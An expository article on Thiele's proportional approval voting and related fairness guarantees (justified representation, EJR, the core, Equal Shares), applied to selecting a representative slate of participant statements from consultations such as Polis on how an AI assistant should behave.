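# Thiele's proportional approval voting and the selection of representative statements for AI

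## The task, the votes and Thiele's rule

A public consultation on how an AI assistant should behave can bring in thousands of short written opinions. A developer can publish, debate or act on only a few, and those few should represent the people who took part. Proportional approval voting (PAV) is a rule for such selections. It picks a fixed number of winners from yes-or-no votes so that groups of voters get winners roughly in proportion to their size. The Danish astronomer and mathematician Thorvald Thiele published it in 1895, with parliamentary elections in mind.

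The obvious alternative, keeping the comments that the most people agree with, can leave almost half of the participants unrepresented. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and the other 49% agree with a different set. The most popular comments then all come from the first set, so the 49% agree with none of the comments selected.

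### Opinions as candidates

Halpern and colleagues observe that choosing comments based on people's agreement and disagreement is the same problem as electing a committee by approval ballots, on which each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable. The opinions, or *statements*, are the candidates, and the n *participants* are the voters. A participant who agrees with a statement casts an *approval vote* for it, and the k winning statements form a *slate*, which corresponds to the committee.

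The translation loses some information. An approval vote doesn't record strength of feeling, and a participant who finds a statement repugnant counts the same as one who has no view on it, since neither approves. In return, people can answer quickly. Aziz, Brill and colleagues note in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that approval ballots require less effort from voters than full rankings do. With thousands of statements, a full ranking is infeasible. Even a yes or no on every statement is more than most people will give, and on platforms such as Polis, a common source of such votes, each participant votes on only a fraction of the comments. The rule is easiest to understand with complete votes, so we assume for now that everyone has voted on every statement.

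Statements also aren't grouped into party lists beforehand, and one participant may agree with statements from several camps. Thiele designed his rule for ballots of this kind.

### Thiele's proposal

In the 1890s the larger Swedish cities elected several members of parliament at once by the Block Vote, in which each voter named as many candidates as there were seats and the candidates with the most votes won. Janson (2016), in *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods*, recounts that this tended to give every seat to the largest party once parties began to organise. Party lists were one remedy. In 1894 the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed another, which let voters combine candidates from different parties on one ballot. Thiele responded a year later with a rival method for the same kind of ballot.

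Thiele supposed that voters feel more satisfied the more of their candidates win, and that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total satisfaction. The first winner a voter approves adds 1 to the total, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Applied to statements, a participant who approves j of the statements on the slate contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/j

and the *PAV score* of the slate is the sum of these contributions over all participants. PAV selects the slate with the highest score. Someone who approves nothing on the slate contributes 0, someone who approves one statement contributes 1, and someone who approves three contributes about 1.83.

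The shrinking fractions protect minorities. A new statement that ten participants approve adds 10 points if those ten approve nothing already on the slate. It adds only 5 if each already approves one statement there, and 3.3 if each approves two. A group with one statement on the slate therefore needs twice as many supporters to win a second as a group with none needs to win its first.

Thiele knew that finding the best set was laborious. With 30 candidates for 10 seats, there are 30,045,015 sets to compare. So he also offered shortcuts, one of which fills the seats one at a time. A ballot counts as a full vote until one of its candidates wins, then as half a vote until a second wins, then as a third of a vote.

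Sweden adopted this sequential version in 1909, but only to help choose which of a party's candidates took its seats. Another method divided the seats among the parties. Within each party, a separate rule first gave seats to the names that enough of the party's voters had put at the top of their ballots, and Thiele's method then filled any that remained. In the 1911 election it filled 18 of the 230 seats in the directly elected chamber. Tenow, an early Swedish critic who wrote while the law was in force, found it remarkable that all the faulty results reported so far had nonetheless come from Thiele's part of the procedure. Janson attributes much of the trouble to combining a rule that depended on the order of names on the ballot with one that ignored it, but also reports that a royal commission found faults in Thiele's method itself. In 1921 the country switched to a version of Phragmén's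 method. The episode is weak evidence about using PAV to choose opinions, because Sweden never used the full optimisation and applied the sequential version only within parties. Forest Simmons reinvented the full rule in 2001, and the name "proportional approval voting" dates from then.

### Three sets of weights

Total satisfaction can be calculated with sequences other than 1, 1/2, 1/3. Thiele considered two others and thought the right one depended on the purpose of the election.

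With weights 1, 1, 1, ..., every approval counts in full and the rule becomes plain approval voting, that is, the popularity list. Thiele recommended it for choosing a governing body, where he thought each new member mattered as much as the first. With weights 1, 0, 0, ..., a voter's second approved winner adds nothing. Thiele proposed this for a committee that has to investigate an issue thoroughly, because he saw no point in seating several people with the same opinion. This rule is now called the Chamberlin–Courant rule. He intended the fractions for the cases in between, above all the election of representatives.

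The choice of weights for statements also depends on the slate's purpose. A developer who wants to see every kind of view once, perhaps to look for objections nobody had thought of, has a reason to use the weights 1, 0, 0. If readers will take a slate of six statements as a picture of what the participants think, the number of places each view gets matters too.

A small example shows how the three differ. Twelve participants fall into three blocs of 6, 4 and 2. Each participant approves all of their own bloc's statements and no others. Every bloc has at least six statements, and the slate has six places.

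| Slate (places for the blocs of 6, 4 and 2) | Points from the bloc of 6 | Points from the bloc of 4 | Points from the bloc of 2 | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-0-0 | 6 × 2.45 = 14.7 | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |
| 1-1-4 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2.083 = 4.17 | 14.17 |
| 3-2-1 | 6 × 1.833 = 11 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 19 |

Approval voting chooses 6-0-0, because each of the largest bloc's statements has six approvals and no other statement has more than four. Chamberlin–Courant gives 1-1-4 and 3-2-1 the same top score, because everyone approves at least one statement in each.

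Chamberlin–Courant sometimes ranks a lopsided slate above a more proportional one. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 98 of 100 voters approve both a and b, one approves only c, one approves only d, and there are three seats. Chamberlin–Courant gives two of the seats to c and d, which have one supporter each, because electing them with either a or b gives every voter at least one candidate they approve.

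PAV's choice in the twelve-person example follows from what each further statement would add to the score.

| Bloc | First statement | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 participants | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 participants | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 2 participants | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The six largest entries are 6, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and they sum to 19. Three belong to the largest bloc, two to the middle one and one to the smallest. The next largest entry is 1.5, so no other split reaches the same score. This 3-2-1 split is also exactly proportional to the bloc sizes of 6, 4 and 2.

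### The link to party seats

Parliaments use the same table to share out seats. Under the D'Hondt method, which the Belgian Victor D'Hondt proposed in 1878, officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the seats to the largest results. Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016), in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, count over 40 countries that use it. They prove that PAV gives the same result as D'Hondt whenever each voter approves all of one party's candidates and no others. A theorem in *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017) shows that PAV is the only rule with this property among a broad family of rules that add up points voter by voter.

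PAV also inherits D'Hondt's rounding, which favours large groups. In an example from Brill and colleagues, 100 voters split 6, 7, 39 and 48 over ten seats, and D'Hondt gives the parties 0, 0, 4 and 6 seats. The Sainte-Laguë method, which divides by 1, 3, 5 and so on, gives them 1, 1, 4 and 4. Using the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 in Thiele's scheme would treat small groups in the same, more favourable way, so the choice of 1, 1/2, 1/3 needs a justification. One reason is that, among methods that divide votes in this way, only D'Hondt guarantees every party at least its exact share rounded down. For example, a party with 48% of the votes has an exact share of 4.8 of the ten seats, so it is guaranteed at least four.

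### What a group can claim

Participants in a consultation rarely divide into clearly separate groups, so a similar minimum guarantee of representation for opinions has to work without parties. Aziz and colleagues developed one in two steps.

If n participants share k places, then intuitively a group of n/k participants is large enough to deserve one. *Justified representation* (JR) requires that in every group of at least n/k participants who all approve some statement in common, at least one member approves a statement on the slate. In the twelve-person example, n/k is 2. The slate 6-0-0 fails JR because the blocs of four and two are both large enough, but nobody in either bloc approves a statement on the slate. The slate 1-1-4 passes because every participant approves at least one statement on it, even though it gives half of the participants only one of the six places and a sixth of them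 four.

The second step gives larger groups a larger claim. For a number ℓ, a *cohesive group* is a group of at least ℓ·n/k participants who all approve the same ℓ statements. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) requires that, for every ℓ, each cohesive group has a member who approves at least ℓ statements on the slate. The case ℓ = 1 is JR. Under EJR, a very large group whose members have only one approved statement in common can claim only one place on the slate.

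The slate 1-1-4 fails this test. The bloc of six has 3 × 2 members who agree on at least three statements, so at least one of them should approve at least three statements on the slate, but none approves more than one. By the same reasoning, the bloc of four is entitled to two statements but gets only one. The three blocs are entitled to three, two and one statements, which fill all six places, so 3-2-1 is the only split that meets EJR here.

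The guarantee promises ℓ statements to only one member of a group because promising them to every member can be impossible, even for ℓ = 1. Suppose there are nine participants, three places and four statements. Participants 1 to 3 approve the first statement, 3 to 5 the second, 5 to 7 the third and 7 to 9 the fourth. Each statement has three supporters, enough to deserve a place. Each also has a supporter who approves nothing else, so satisfying all nine participants would take all four statements, one more than the slate can hold.

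EJR, by contrast, is always achievable, because PAV always achieves it. Aziz and colleagues also show that no other weights in Thiele's family guarantee it, provided the first weight is 1. Janson reports Tenow's objection that Thiele had really judged his methods by their results, so the voters' "satisfaction" was a fiction chosen to fit. Tenow may well be right, but the objection does the rule little harm, because the case for the fractions can rest on what they secure for groups. It doesn't require that a second agreeable statement please a participant exactly half as much as the first.

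Thiele's weights guarantee less when groups overlap. Janson discusses an example from Gustav Cassel, who wrote on proportional elections in 1903. There are nine seats. One camp of 4,200 voters approves three candidates whom everybody likes and six of its own. The other camp, with 1,710 voters, approves the same three and six different ones. The three shared candidates win under Thiele's weights, and each ballot then counts as a quarter of a vote or less. Even the sixth of the larger camp's own candidates adds 4,200/9, or about 467 points, while the first of the smaller camp's would add only 1,710/4, or 427.5, so the larger camp takes all six remaining seats. Phragmén's method would give the larger camp four of those seats and the smaller camp two.

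Thiele's outcome satisfies EJR. The smaller camp has 2.6 times the n/k voters required for one seat, so EJR entitles it to two approved winners, and the shared candidates already supply three. In a consultation, the shared candidates would be statements that nearly everyone accepts, such as that an assistant should not lie. A slate can combine a few of these with the majority's own opinions, omit all the views distinctive to 29% of the participants, and still satisfy EJR.

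## Computing a slate and checking that it is proportional

Aziz and colleagues proved in 2017 that a slate with the highest PAV score always satisfies EJR. Their proof is short and works by swapping one statement for another. The same idea gives a fast way to find proportional slates and a simple way to test whether a slate chosen by other means is proportional.

### Why the highest-scoring slate satisfies EJR

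Suppose the slate with the highest PAV score violates EJR. Then for some ℓ there is a cohesive group in which nobody approves more than ℓ − 1 statements on the slate. At least one of the ℓ statements that all its members approve is missing from the slate, because otherwise every member would approve ℓ statements on it.

Adding that missing statement temporarily enlarges the slate to k + 1 statements. Each member of the group approved at most ℓ − 1 statements in the original slate, so the new one adds at least 1/ℓ to each member's contribution to the score. The group has at least ℓ·n/k members, so the score rises by at least n/k.

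One of the k + 1 statements must now be removed. Removing a statement lowers the score by 1/j points for each supporter who approves j of the k + 1 statements. A participant who approves j statements contributes 1/j to j of these losses, or 1 point in total, and a participant who approves none contributes 0. The k + 1 losses therefore sum to at most n and average at most n/(k + 1), so removing at least one of the statements lowers the score by no more than n/(k + 1). That statement can't be the new one, because removing the new one would lower the score by at least n/k, which is more. Keeping the new statement and removing the one with the smaller loss gives a slate of k statements that scores higher than the original, so the original slate didn't have the highest score.

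In the slate 1-1-4 from the twelve-person example, the bloc of six has one statement and deserves three. Giving that bloc a second statement adds 3 points to the score, and removing one of the smallest bloc's four statements subtracts 0.5, so the swap raises the score from 14.17 to 16.67.

The proof works only if the weights are exactly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the j-th weight were larger than 1/j, one participant could account for more than 1 point of the losses. If it were smaller, the group's gain could fall short of n/k. No other weights in Thiele's family guarantee EJR. For example, the Sainte-Laguë weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on fail when 20 participants fill five places and are split into one bloc of eight and four blocs of three. EJR entitles the bloc of eight to two statements. Under these weights its second statement adds 8/3 points, while the first statement of each small bloc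 adds 3, so each small bloc gets a place and the bloc of eight gets only one. Under PAV the large bloc's second statement adds 4 points, so it gets a place.

### Finding a slate

Finding the highest-scoring slate is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly on every input unless P = NP. With 200 statements and ten places, there are about 2.2 × 10^16 possible slates. Some special cases are easier. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (Peters, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) mentions one in which the candidates lie along a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. Opinions in an open consultation are unlikely to fit this pattern.

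Thiele's sequential method, which fills the places one at a time, is quick and always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible score. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a slate is proportional. Aziz and colleagues show that the sequential method can fail even JR with as few as six places. Peters and colleagues found the same weakness in an algorithm that guarantees 79% of the highest score, which is about the best any fast algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP.

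JR alone is easy to secure by repeatedly picking the statement with the most supporters among participants who approve nothing on the slate so far. If n/k participants who approve a common statement still approved nothing on the final slate, each of the k picks would have reached at least n/k new participants. Together the picks would have reached all n participants, so no such group can exist.

For a time researchers conjectured that finding a slate that satisfies EJR was NP-hard too. Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Average Satisfaction and Extended Justified Representation in Polynomial Time*, refuted this with local-search PAV:

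1. Start with any k statements.
2. Look for a statement on the slate and one off it whose exchange would raise the PAV score by at least n/k².
3. Make the exchange and look again. Stop when no such pair remains.

In the twelve-person example, n/k² is 0.33. Starting from the popularity list 6-0-0, the algorithm can first swap one of the largest bloc's statements for one from the bloc of four, which adds 4 points and subtracts 1. It can then swap in a statement from the smallest bloc, for a net gain of 0.8, and finally a second statement from the bloc of four, for a net gain of 0.5. These three swaps raise the score from 14.7 to 19 and change the slate to 3-2-1, where the algorithm stops.

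Each swap raises the score by at least n/k², and the score cannot exceed n(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k), so the number of swaps is limited. A slate of ten statements needs at most 292 swaps. If there are 200 statements to choose from, the algorithm has 1,900 possible swaps to check before making each one.

The threshold of n/k² is low enough to preserve EJR. When a group has less representation than EJR guarantees, removing the newly added statement would lower the score by at least n/k, so the losses from removing each of the k older ones sum to at most n − n/k and average at most n/k − n/k². Removing the older statement with the smallest loss therefore leaves a net gain of at least n/k², and the algorithm can't stop while such a group exists.

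Local search can still stop too early. *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting* (Kraiczy and Elkind, 2024) gives an example with 90 voters and three places. Fifty-six voters approve the same three candidates, 28 approve two others, and six approve only themselves. If the algorithm starts with the majority's three candidates, replacing one with a minority candidate would add 28 points and subtract 18.67. The net gain of 9.33 is below the threshold of 10, so the majority keeps all three places. This result satisfies EJR because the 28 voters are just short of the 30 required for a place, but giving the majority two places and the minority one would fit the votes much better.

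One remedy is to lower the threshold. Peters and colleagues use 1/(2k²), which doesn't grow with the number of participants. The running time remains polynomial, and in the 90-voter example the algorithm would make the swap. Accepting any swap that raises the score is riskier. Kraiczy and Elkind proved that this can take on the order of k^(log k) swaps, more than any polynomial in k, if the algorithm goes through the possible swaps in a fixed order and makes the first improvement it finds. Whether the same can happen when it always makes the best available swap is an open question.

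Peters and colleagues also found that local search can stop at a slate with only two thirds of the highest score. That slate can also fail *Pareto optimality*, meaning that another slate would give every participant at least as many approved statements and give someone more. To improve on this, they choose the starting slate more carefully. They first solve an easier problem in which statements can take up fractions of a place, round the result to a real slate without losing value, and run local search from there. The final slate satisfies EJR and reaches at least 79% of the highest score, and no other slate is better for every participant. A developer who wants a fast procedure with guarantees would do better to start this way than from an arbitrary slate.

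### Testing a slate

A developer may also want to test a slate that an editor or another algorithm picked. Checking directly whether it satisfies EJR is coNP-hard, so again no fast method exists unless P = NP. The check is hard because any set of participants who agree on some set of statements could be an underrepresented group.

Halpern and colleagues use a simpler test. By the first half of the proof above, whenever a cohesive group is short-changed, adding some missing statement would raise the score by at least n/k, or 1/k per participant. If every possible addition would raise the score per participant by less than 1/k, no such group exists and the slate satisfies EJR. With 200 statements and ten places, this takes 190 small calculations. Halpern and colleagues summarise the result as

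α̂ = 1/(k × largest gain)

where the gain is the rise in score per participant from adding one statement. A slate passes if α̂ is above 1.

| Slate | Most valuable addition | Gain per participant | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1 | fourth statement for the bloc of six, 1.5 points | 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 1-1-4 | second statement for the bloc of six, 3 points | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 6-0-0 | first statement for the bloc of four, 4 points | 0.333 | 0.5 |

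A value below 1 still gives a guarantee, but only for larger groups. At 0.67, it holds for groups more than 1.5 times as large as EJR normally requires. Slates from PAV and local-search PAV always pass the check.

A slate can fail the test and still satisfy EJR. Suppose a slate has six statements, and five of the twelve participants all approve a statement that isn't on it. Each of the five approves one statement on the slate, each a different one, and they agree on nothing else. EJR entitles them to one statement because they have only one in common, and they already have that. But adding the missing statement would add 2.5 points, more than n/k = 2, so the slate fails the test, with α̂ = 0.8.

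In such a case the test is arguably right and EJR too lenient. Skowron (2026) points out in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* that large cohesive groups are rare in practice, so EJR often fails to rule out disproportionate results. In 2023, Markus Brill and Jannik Peters proposed a stricter condition, EJR+, which does not require a group to share ℓ statements. If at least ℓ·n/k participants all approve a single missing statement, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ statements on the slate. The five participants exceed the four needed for ℓ = 2, and none of them approves two statements on the slate, so the slate violates EJR+. Every slate that passes the gain test satisfies EJR+. EJR+ is also easy to check directly, because a slate violates it exactly when, for some missing statement and some ℓ, at least ℓ·n/k of the statement's supporters approve fewer than ℓ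 statements on the slate.

### What EJR leaves out

EJR protects only one member of each cohesive group, but PAV also gives a guarantee for the group's average. Skowron and colleagues proved that under both PAV and its local-search version, the members of such a group approve more than ℓ − 1 statements on average, and that no rule can guarantee any fixed amount beyond ℓ − 1. A group entitled to five statements therefore averages more than four. For a group entitled to one, the average need only exceed zero, so most of its members may agree with nothing on the slate.

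A developer might prefer to give every participant one statement. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2017), by Luis Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, defines *perfect representation* for this purpose and shows that it can be incompatible with EJR. A slate provides perfect representation if the participants can be split into k equal groups, each with its own statement on the slate that all its members approve. A small example has eight participants and four places on the slate. Participants 1 to 4 all approve statements a and b. In addition, participants 1 and 5 approve c, 2 and 6 approve d, 3 and 7 approve e, and 4 and 8 approve f. The only slate with perfect representation is c, d, e and f, because participants 5 to 8 each approve only one statement. But participants 1 to 4 make up half of the participants and agree on two statements, so EJR requires that at least one of them approve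 two statements on the slate, and each approves only one.

PAV selects a, b and two of the other statements. This slate scores 8.67, while the perfectly representative slate scores 8, but it leaves two participants without any statement they approve. If the purpose of the slate is to let every participant find their view in it, this is the wrong slate. Balanced justified representation, which matters later for slates written by a language model, also counts one statement per participant.

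A more demanding test is *core stability*. Any group of participants, cohesive or not, may propose its own set of statements, one for every n/k members. A slate is in the core if no group can propose a set in which every member approves more statements than on the slate.

PAV can fail this test. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with four voters and eight places. Voters 1 and 2 both approve c1 and c2, plus one candidate each that nobody else approves. Voters 3 and 4 approve the same six other candidates. One of the highest-scoring committees consists of c1, c2 and those six. But voters 1 and 2 are half of the electorate, so they can claim four places. If they filled these with c1, c2 and their two individual candidates, each would have three approved winners instead of two. Another committee with the same PAV score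 avoids the problem. With up to eight places, at least one of the highest-scoring committees is always in the core, but this doesn't hold for larger committees in general.

For years, the main open question in this field was whether a core-stable committee always exists. Becker and colleagues showed in 2026 that one does, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

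Their rule builds on a new reading of PAV, in which each participant divides one point equally among a reserve and the statements they approve on the slate. Someone who approves u statements on the slate puts 1/(u + 1) into each share, which is also what one more approved statement would add to the PAV score. A slate therefore passes the gain test exactly when the supporters of each missing statement together hold less than n/k in reserve. But PAV doesn't limit how much a winning statement collects. In the four-voter example, c1 and c2 each collect 2/3 of a point although n/k is 1/2, so voters 1 and 2 contribute more than necessary. The new rule caps what each winning statement collects at n/k, lets participants divide their point unevenly, and looks for the slate on which the divisions are as even as possible.

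Like PAV, the rule also satisfies both EJR+ and Pareto optimality, a combination that Peters and colleagues had found in no natural rule except PAV. Its fast version does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Chris Dong that no fast algorithm can combine that property with even JR unless P = NP. PAV remains much easier to explain and run. Scoring a slate under PAV takes simple addition, while the published algorithm for the new rule solves an optimisation problem for each slate it considers. With 1,000 participants and ten places, each problem has millions of variables.

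### Paying for a slate from equal budgets

Another test of a slate is whether its supporters could pay for it. Each participant gets a budget of k/n, each statement costs 1, and people can pay only for statements they approve. A slate is *affordable* if these budgets can cover it.

PAV slates can fail this. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, gives an example with 11 voters and three places in which PAV elects a candidate with only two supporters, whose combined budgets come to 6/11, about half the price. PAV gives this candidate the third place because its supporters have no other winner, so it adds more to the score than any other candidate would. This may even be welcome in a slate of opinions, since it shows a view that would otherwise be absent, but it gives two people a place that normally takes 3.67 voters.

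The main rival to PAV, the Method of Equal Shares, uses these budgets to choose the winners. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced it in 2020. Each statement has a price of 1, and a statement is eligible in a round if its supporters together have at least that much left. They would split the price equally, except that anyone with too little left would pay all they have. The method selects the eligible statement for which the largest individual payment is lowest, deducts the payments, and repeats until no remaining statement is affordable.

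In Cassel's example, PAV gives the larger camp all six seats that remain after the three shared candidates. Under Equal Shares, every voter pays the same amount for the shared candidates and keeps two thirds of their budget. The larger camp can then afford four of its own candidates, with 0.26 left over, and the smaller camp can afford one, with 0.74 left over. One seat stays empty. If Phragmén's method fills it, as Peters and Skowron suggested for such cases, the smaller camp wins it and the six seats are split four to two.

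PAV has advantages of its own, some of which appear in a comparison by Baychkov.

| | PAV | Method of Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | NP-hard, but local search preserves EJR | fast |
| EJR and EJR+ | yes | yes |
| Average number of approved statements guaranteed to a group entitled to ℓ | ℓ − 1 | (ℓ − 1)/2 |
| Pareto optimality | yes | no |
| Affordability | not always | yes |
| Fills all k places | yes | not always |

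PAV is also closer to the core. It falls short by at most a factor of two, measured by how much the members of a dissatisfied group could gain, while the known bound for Equal Shares grows with the logarithm of k.

Baychkov's own rule is a version of PAV whose slates are always affordable and satisfy EJR+. It subtracts n/k points for every statement on the slate and allows fewer than k statements, so each statement must add at least n/k points to be included. A local-search version with the same guarantees runs in polynomial time. In Cassel's example, n/k is about 657. The third of the larger camp's own candidates adds 700 points and is elected, but the fourth would add only 600 and the first of the smaller camp's only 427.5. The rule therefore elects the three shared candidates and three from the larger camp, and leaves three seats for the organisers to fill by some other principle.

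Equal Shares is the better choice for a consultation with many statements that nearly everyone accepts, because a minority that agrees with those statements still keeps its places for the views on which it differs. PAV is suitable when the slate must have exactly k statements and the organisers care most about how well large groups do on average.

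## Choosing among people's own statements when votes are missing

The calculations so far assume that every participant has voted on every statement. On Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, participants write short comments and vote to agree or disagree with those the platform shows them. Halpern and colleagues report that in a Taiwanese consultation on ride-sharing, people submitted 197 comments but the average participant voted on only 10.57 of them, about 5%. These votes are too few to calculate a PAV score directly, because a comment's value to a participant depends on how many other comments on the slate they approve.

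Polis lists the comments with the most support among the people who saw them, so a majority's favorites can fill the list. It also groups participants who vote alike and picks comments that distinguish each group, but this doesn't guarantee proportionality.

### Deciding what to show each participant

Halpern and colleagues use a small example to show why the simplest plan, fixing in advance which comments each participant will see, fails. Suppose the slate has two places, half of the participants approve only comment A, and the other half approve both B and C. JR requires A on the slate. But all three comments have 50% approval, so an organiser cannot tell them apart unless some participants vote on at least two of them. Without such votes, the organiser can only pick two at random, which leaves out A a third of the time.

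If these three comments are hidden among m others, a fixed plan has to test a large share of all possible pairs, so the number of tests grows with m². Larger slates allow harder cases, in which comments look alike until participants vote on three or more of them together. For some slate sizes, a fixed plan needs on the order of m^11 queries, each about one set of comments. With 197 comments, and ignoring constants, that is about 10^25 queries.

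The alternative is to let earlier votes determine what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues adapt local-search PAV for this:

1. Start with any slate of k comments.
2. Show new participants the whole slate and a few rival comments.
3. Estimate how much each rival would add to the PAV score per participant.
4. If the best rival would add at least 1/k, swap it for the comment on the slate whose removal costs least, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

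Participants need to see the whole slate because a rival comment they approve adds 1/(j + 1) to the slate's score, where j is the number of comments on the slate they already approve. If the slate has ten places and each participant casts 20 votes, each person votes on the ten current comments and ten rivals. Nineteen sets of ten rivals cover all the rivals in the Taiwanese consultation.

The first version of the method assumes that each query reveals exactly how the whole population would vote on a set of statements. Under this assumption, it reaches EJR after at most about 5,600 queries in the Taiwanese case. In practice, each query reaches one participant, whose answer may not be typical. The second version allows for this noise by asking many participants about each set and averaging their votes. For ten places and 95% certainty, the formula for its worst-case guarantee gives about 600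 billion participants, which is impractical. The figure is still about 350 million if the guarantee only has to cover groups twice as large as EJR requires.

The third version uses votes more efficiently than the second, which discards all earlier votes after each swap and shows every rival equally often, even those almost nobody likes. The third keeps the old votes and calculates confidence bounds, the highest and lowest plausible values for each gain. Suppose an earlier participant approved a rival, voted on six of the ten comments now on the slate, and approved two of those six. The rival is worth 1/3 of a point to this participant if they approve none of the other four, and 1/7 if they approve all four. The algorithm shows the rivals with the highest upper bounds more often, and makes a swap once the lower bound on the improvement is high enough. Its proven worst case is even worse than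 the second version's, so the argument for using it depends on tests.

### Tests on Polis and Reddit

Halpern and colleagues ran simulations on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants and 31 to 1,719 comments. Each participant voted on 20 comments, and each slate contained 5, 7 or 10 comments. They evaluated the slates using α̂, where a value above 1 shows that a slate satisfies EJR.

| Method | Votes it could use | Result |
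|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | all | α̂ below 1 in 38% of cases |
| PAV by swaps | all | α̂ often well above 1 |
| Noisy-vote version | 20 per participant | α̂ often below 1 |
| Confidence-bound version | 20 per participant | α̂ at least 1 in 83% of cases, never below 0.75 |

The popularity list passed in most cases, so PAV isn't always needed, but some of the list's failures were severe. The confidence-bound version had far fewer votes, but even its worst slates gave a guarantee for groups a third larger than EJR requires.

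A second test combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, which are at opposite ends of American politics. It involved selecting ten of 2,135 comments to represent 608 participants. Under approval voting, about 60% of participants approved seven or more of the selected comments, while about 25% approved at most one. With PAV, these shares were about 40% and under 10%. The confidence-bound version produced a similar distribution, although each participant voted on less than 1% of the comments.

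These results have limits. The simulation needed participants' answers to any question it might ask, so Halpern and colleagues used a model to predict the missing votes from the existing ones. In a consultation like Taiwan's, about 95% of the "full" votes would be predictions. Such predictions probably make groups look more clearly defined than they are, which would make the task easier. The researchers also removed every comment that more than 60% of participants approved. They used much narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't apply to the slates in these tests.

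An organiser who is missing some votes could predict them in the same way and then run ordinary PAV. The slate would be proportional to the predicted votes, but not necessarily to the real ones. The adaptive method avoids this problem by asking people about the comments that matter, but the organiser has to control which comments the platform shows. If Polis's own system also needs that control, each system could choose some of the comments shown to every participant, or all of the comments shown to some participants.

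### Complete votes from a random sample

Organisers could instead ask a random sample of people to vote on every statement. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, studies how many complete ballots this takes. The number rises steeply with k, the number of places, because the sample must distinguish groups just large enough to deserve a place from groups just too small. The difference in size is only about 1/k² of the population, and measuring a single score that precisely takes on the order of k⁴ ballots.

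Choosing the slate with the highest PAV score in the sample takes about k⁵ ballots, because the scores of a vast number of slates must all be accurate. Local-search PAV takes about k⁶. Kehne's new rule takes about k⁴. It starts with a roughly optimal slate, then exchanges large groups of statements, then smaller and smaller ones, drawing new ballots as it goes. Smaller exchanges require more precise estimates but leave fewer alternatives to compare, which keeps the number of ballots down. Kehne also proves that some populations require at least k³ ballots under any rule. For ten places, the number of ballots needed in the worst case is therefore between 1,000 and 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors.

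Most consultations should need fewer ballots than the worst case. Kehne shows that about k² ballots are enough for JR if at least one statement has the support of a share of the population that doesn't shrink as k grows. The hard cases look artificial, with people split into about k equal blocs that hardly overlap. In tests on ballots from participatory budgeting in Warsaw and Amsterdam, where residents vote on public projects, PAV and other proportional rules needed far fewer ballots than the worst-case bounds suggest.

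Voting on all 197 comments takes about as many votes as 19 average participants cast in Taiwan, so this approach suits a shortlist or a paid panel. It also addresses self-selection, which better comment routing can't fix. Kehne assumes that participants are drawn at random from the population, as do Halpern and colleagues, but people choose whether to join an open consultation. Without a random sample, a slate can at best be proportional to the people who took part.

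### How other selection methods compare

Platforms often select comments by criteria other than proportionality, such as civility or *bridging*, which favours comments with support across opposing groups. Bridging can favour moderate comments and leave out people with stronger views. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps such criteria but requires the selected comments to satisfy JR. On comments about campus protests from Remesh, a commercial consultation platform, the JR requirement gave more participants a comment they approved without worsening the conversation on the researchers' other measures.

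However, JR left most of the slate unconstrained. When Revel and colleagues selected eight comments, one or two were typically enough to satisfy it, according to Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. If 80% of participants approve one selected comment, JR requires a second only if at least 12.5% of all participants, all from the remaining 20%, approve another comment in common. The other six or seven places can go to any comments. This leaves a platform room to select for civility or bridging, but it makes JR a weak basis for calling the whole slate representative.

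Hafid and colleagues compared several selection methods on six questions about protests, again using Remesh data. On the two most controversial questions, methods based on JR or balanced justified representation did best on slates of two or three statements, leaving the fewest participants without a statement they approved. Balanced justified representation is a variant of JR that spreads participants evenly over the statements. Popularity did no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. Bridging did better than popularity but usually worse than the JR methods. On somewhat larger slates, a method that looked for dissimilar opinions could beat JR.

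The comparison doesn't include PAV, and counting the participants who approve nothing on the slate favours rules such as Chamberlin–Courant over PAV. The results are therefore less useful for choosing a rule when a slate of ten should reflect the sizes of groups.

### Popular, duplicate and late comments

Near-universal comments make EJR easy to satisfy, as in Cassel's example, so Halpern and colleagues removed them and suggest that organisers may want to do the same. But a 60% threshold also removes contested views held by a large majority. A proposal that 65% of participants support and 35% oppose belongs on the slate. A better filter would separate out comments that every major opinion group approves. Organisers could publish these as points of agreement and use PAV for the rest.

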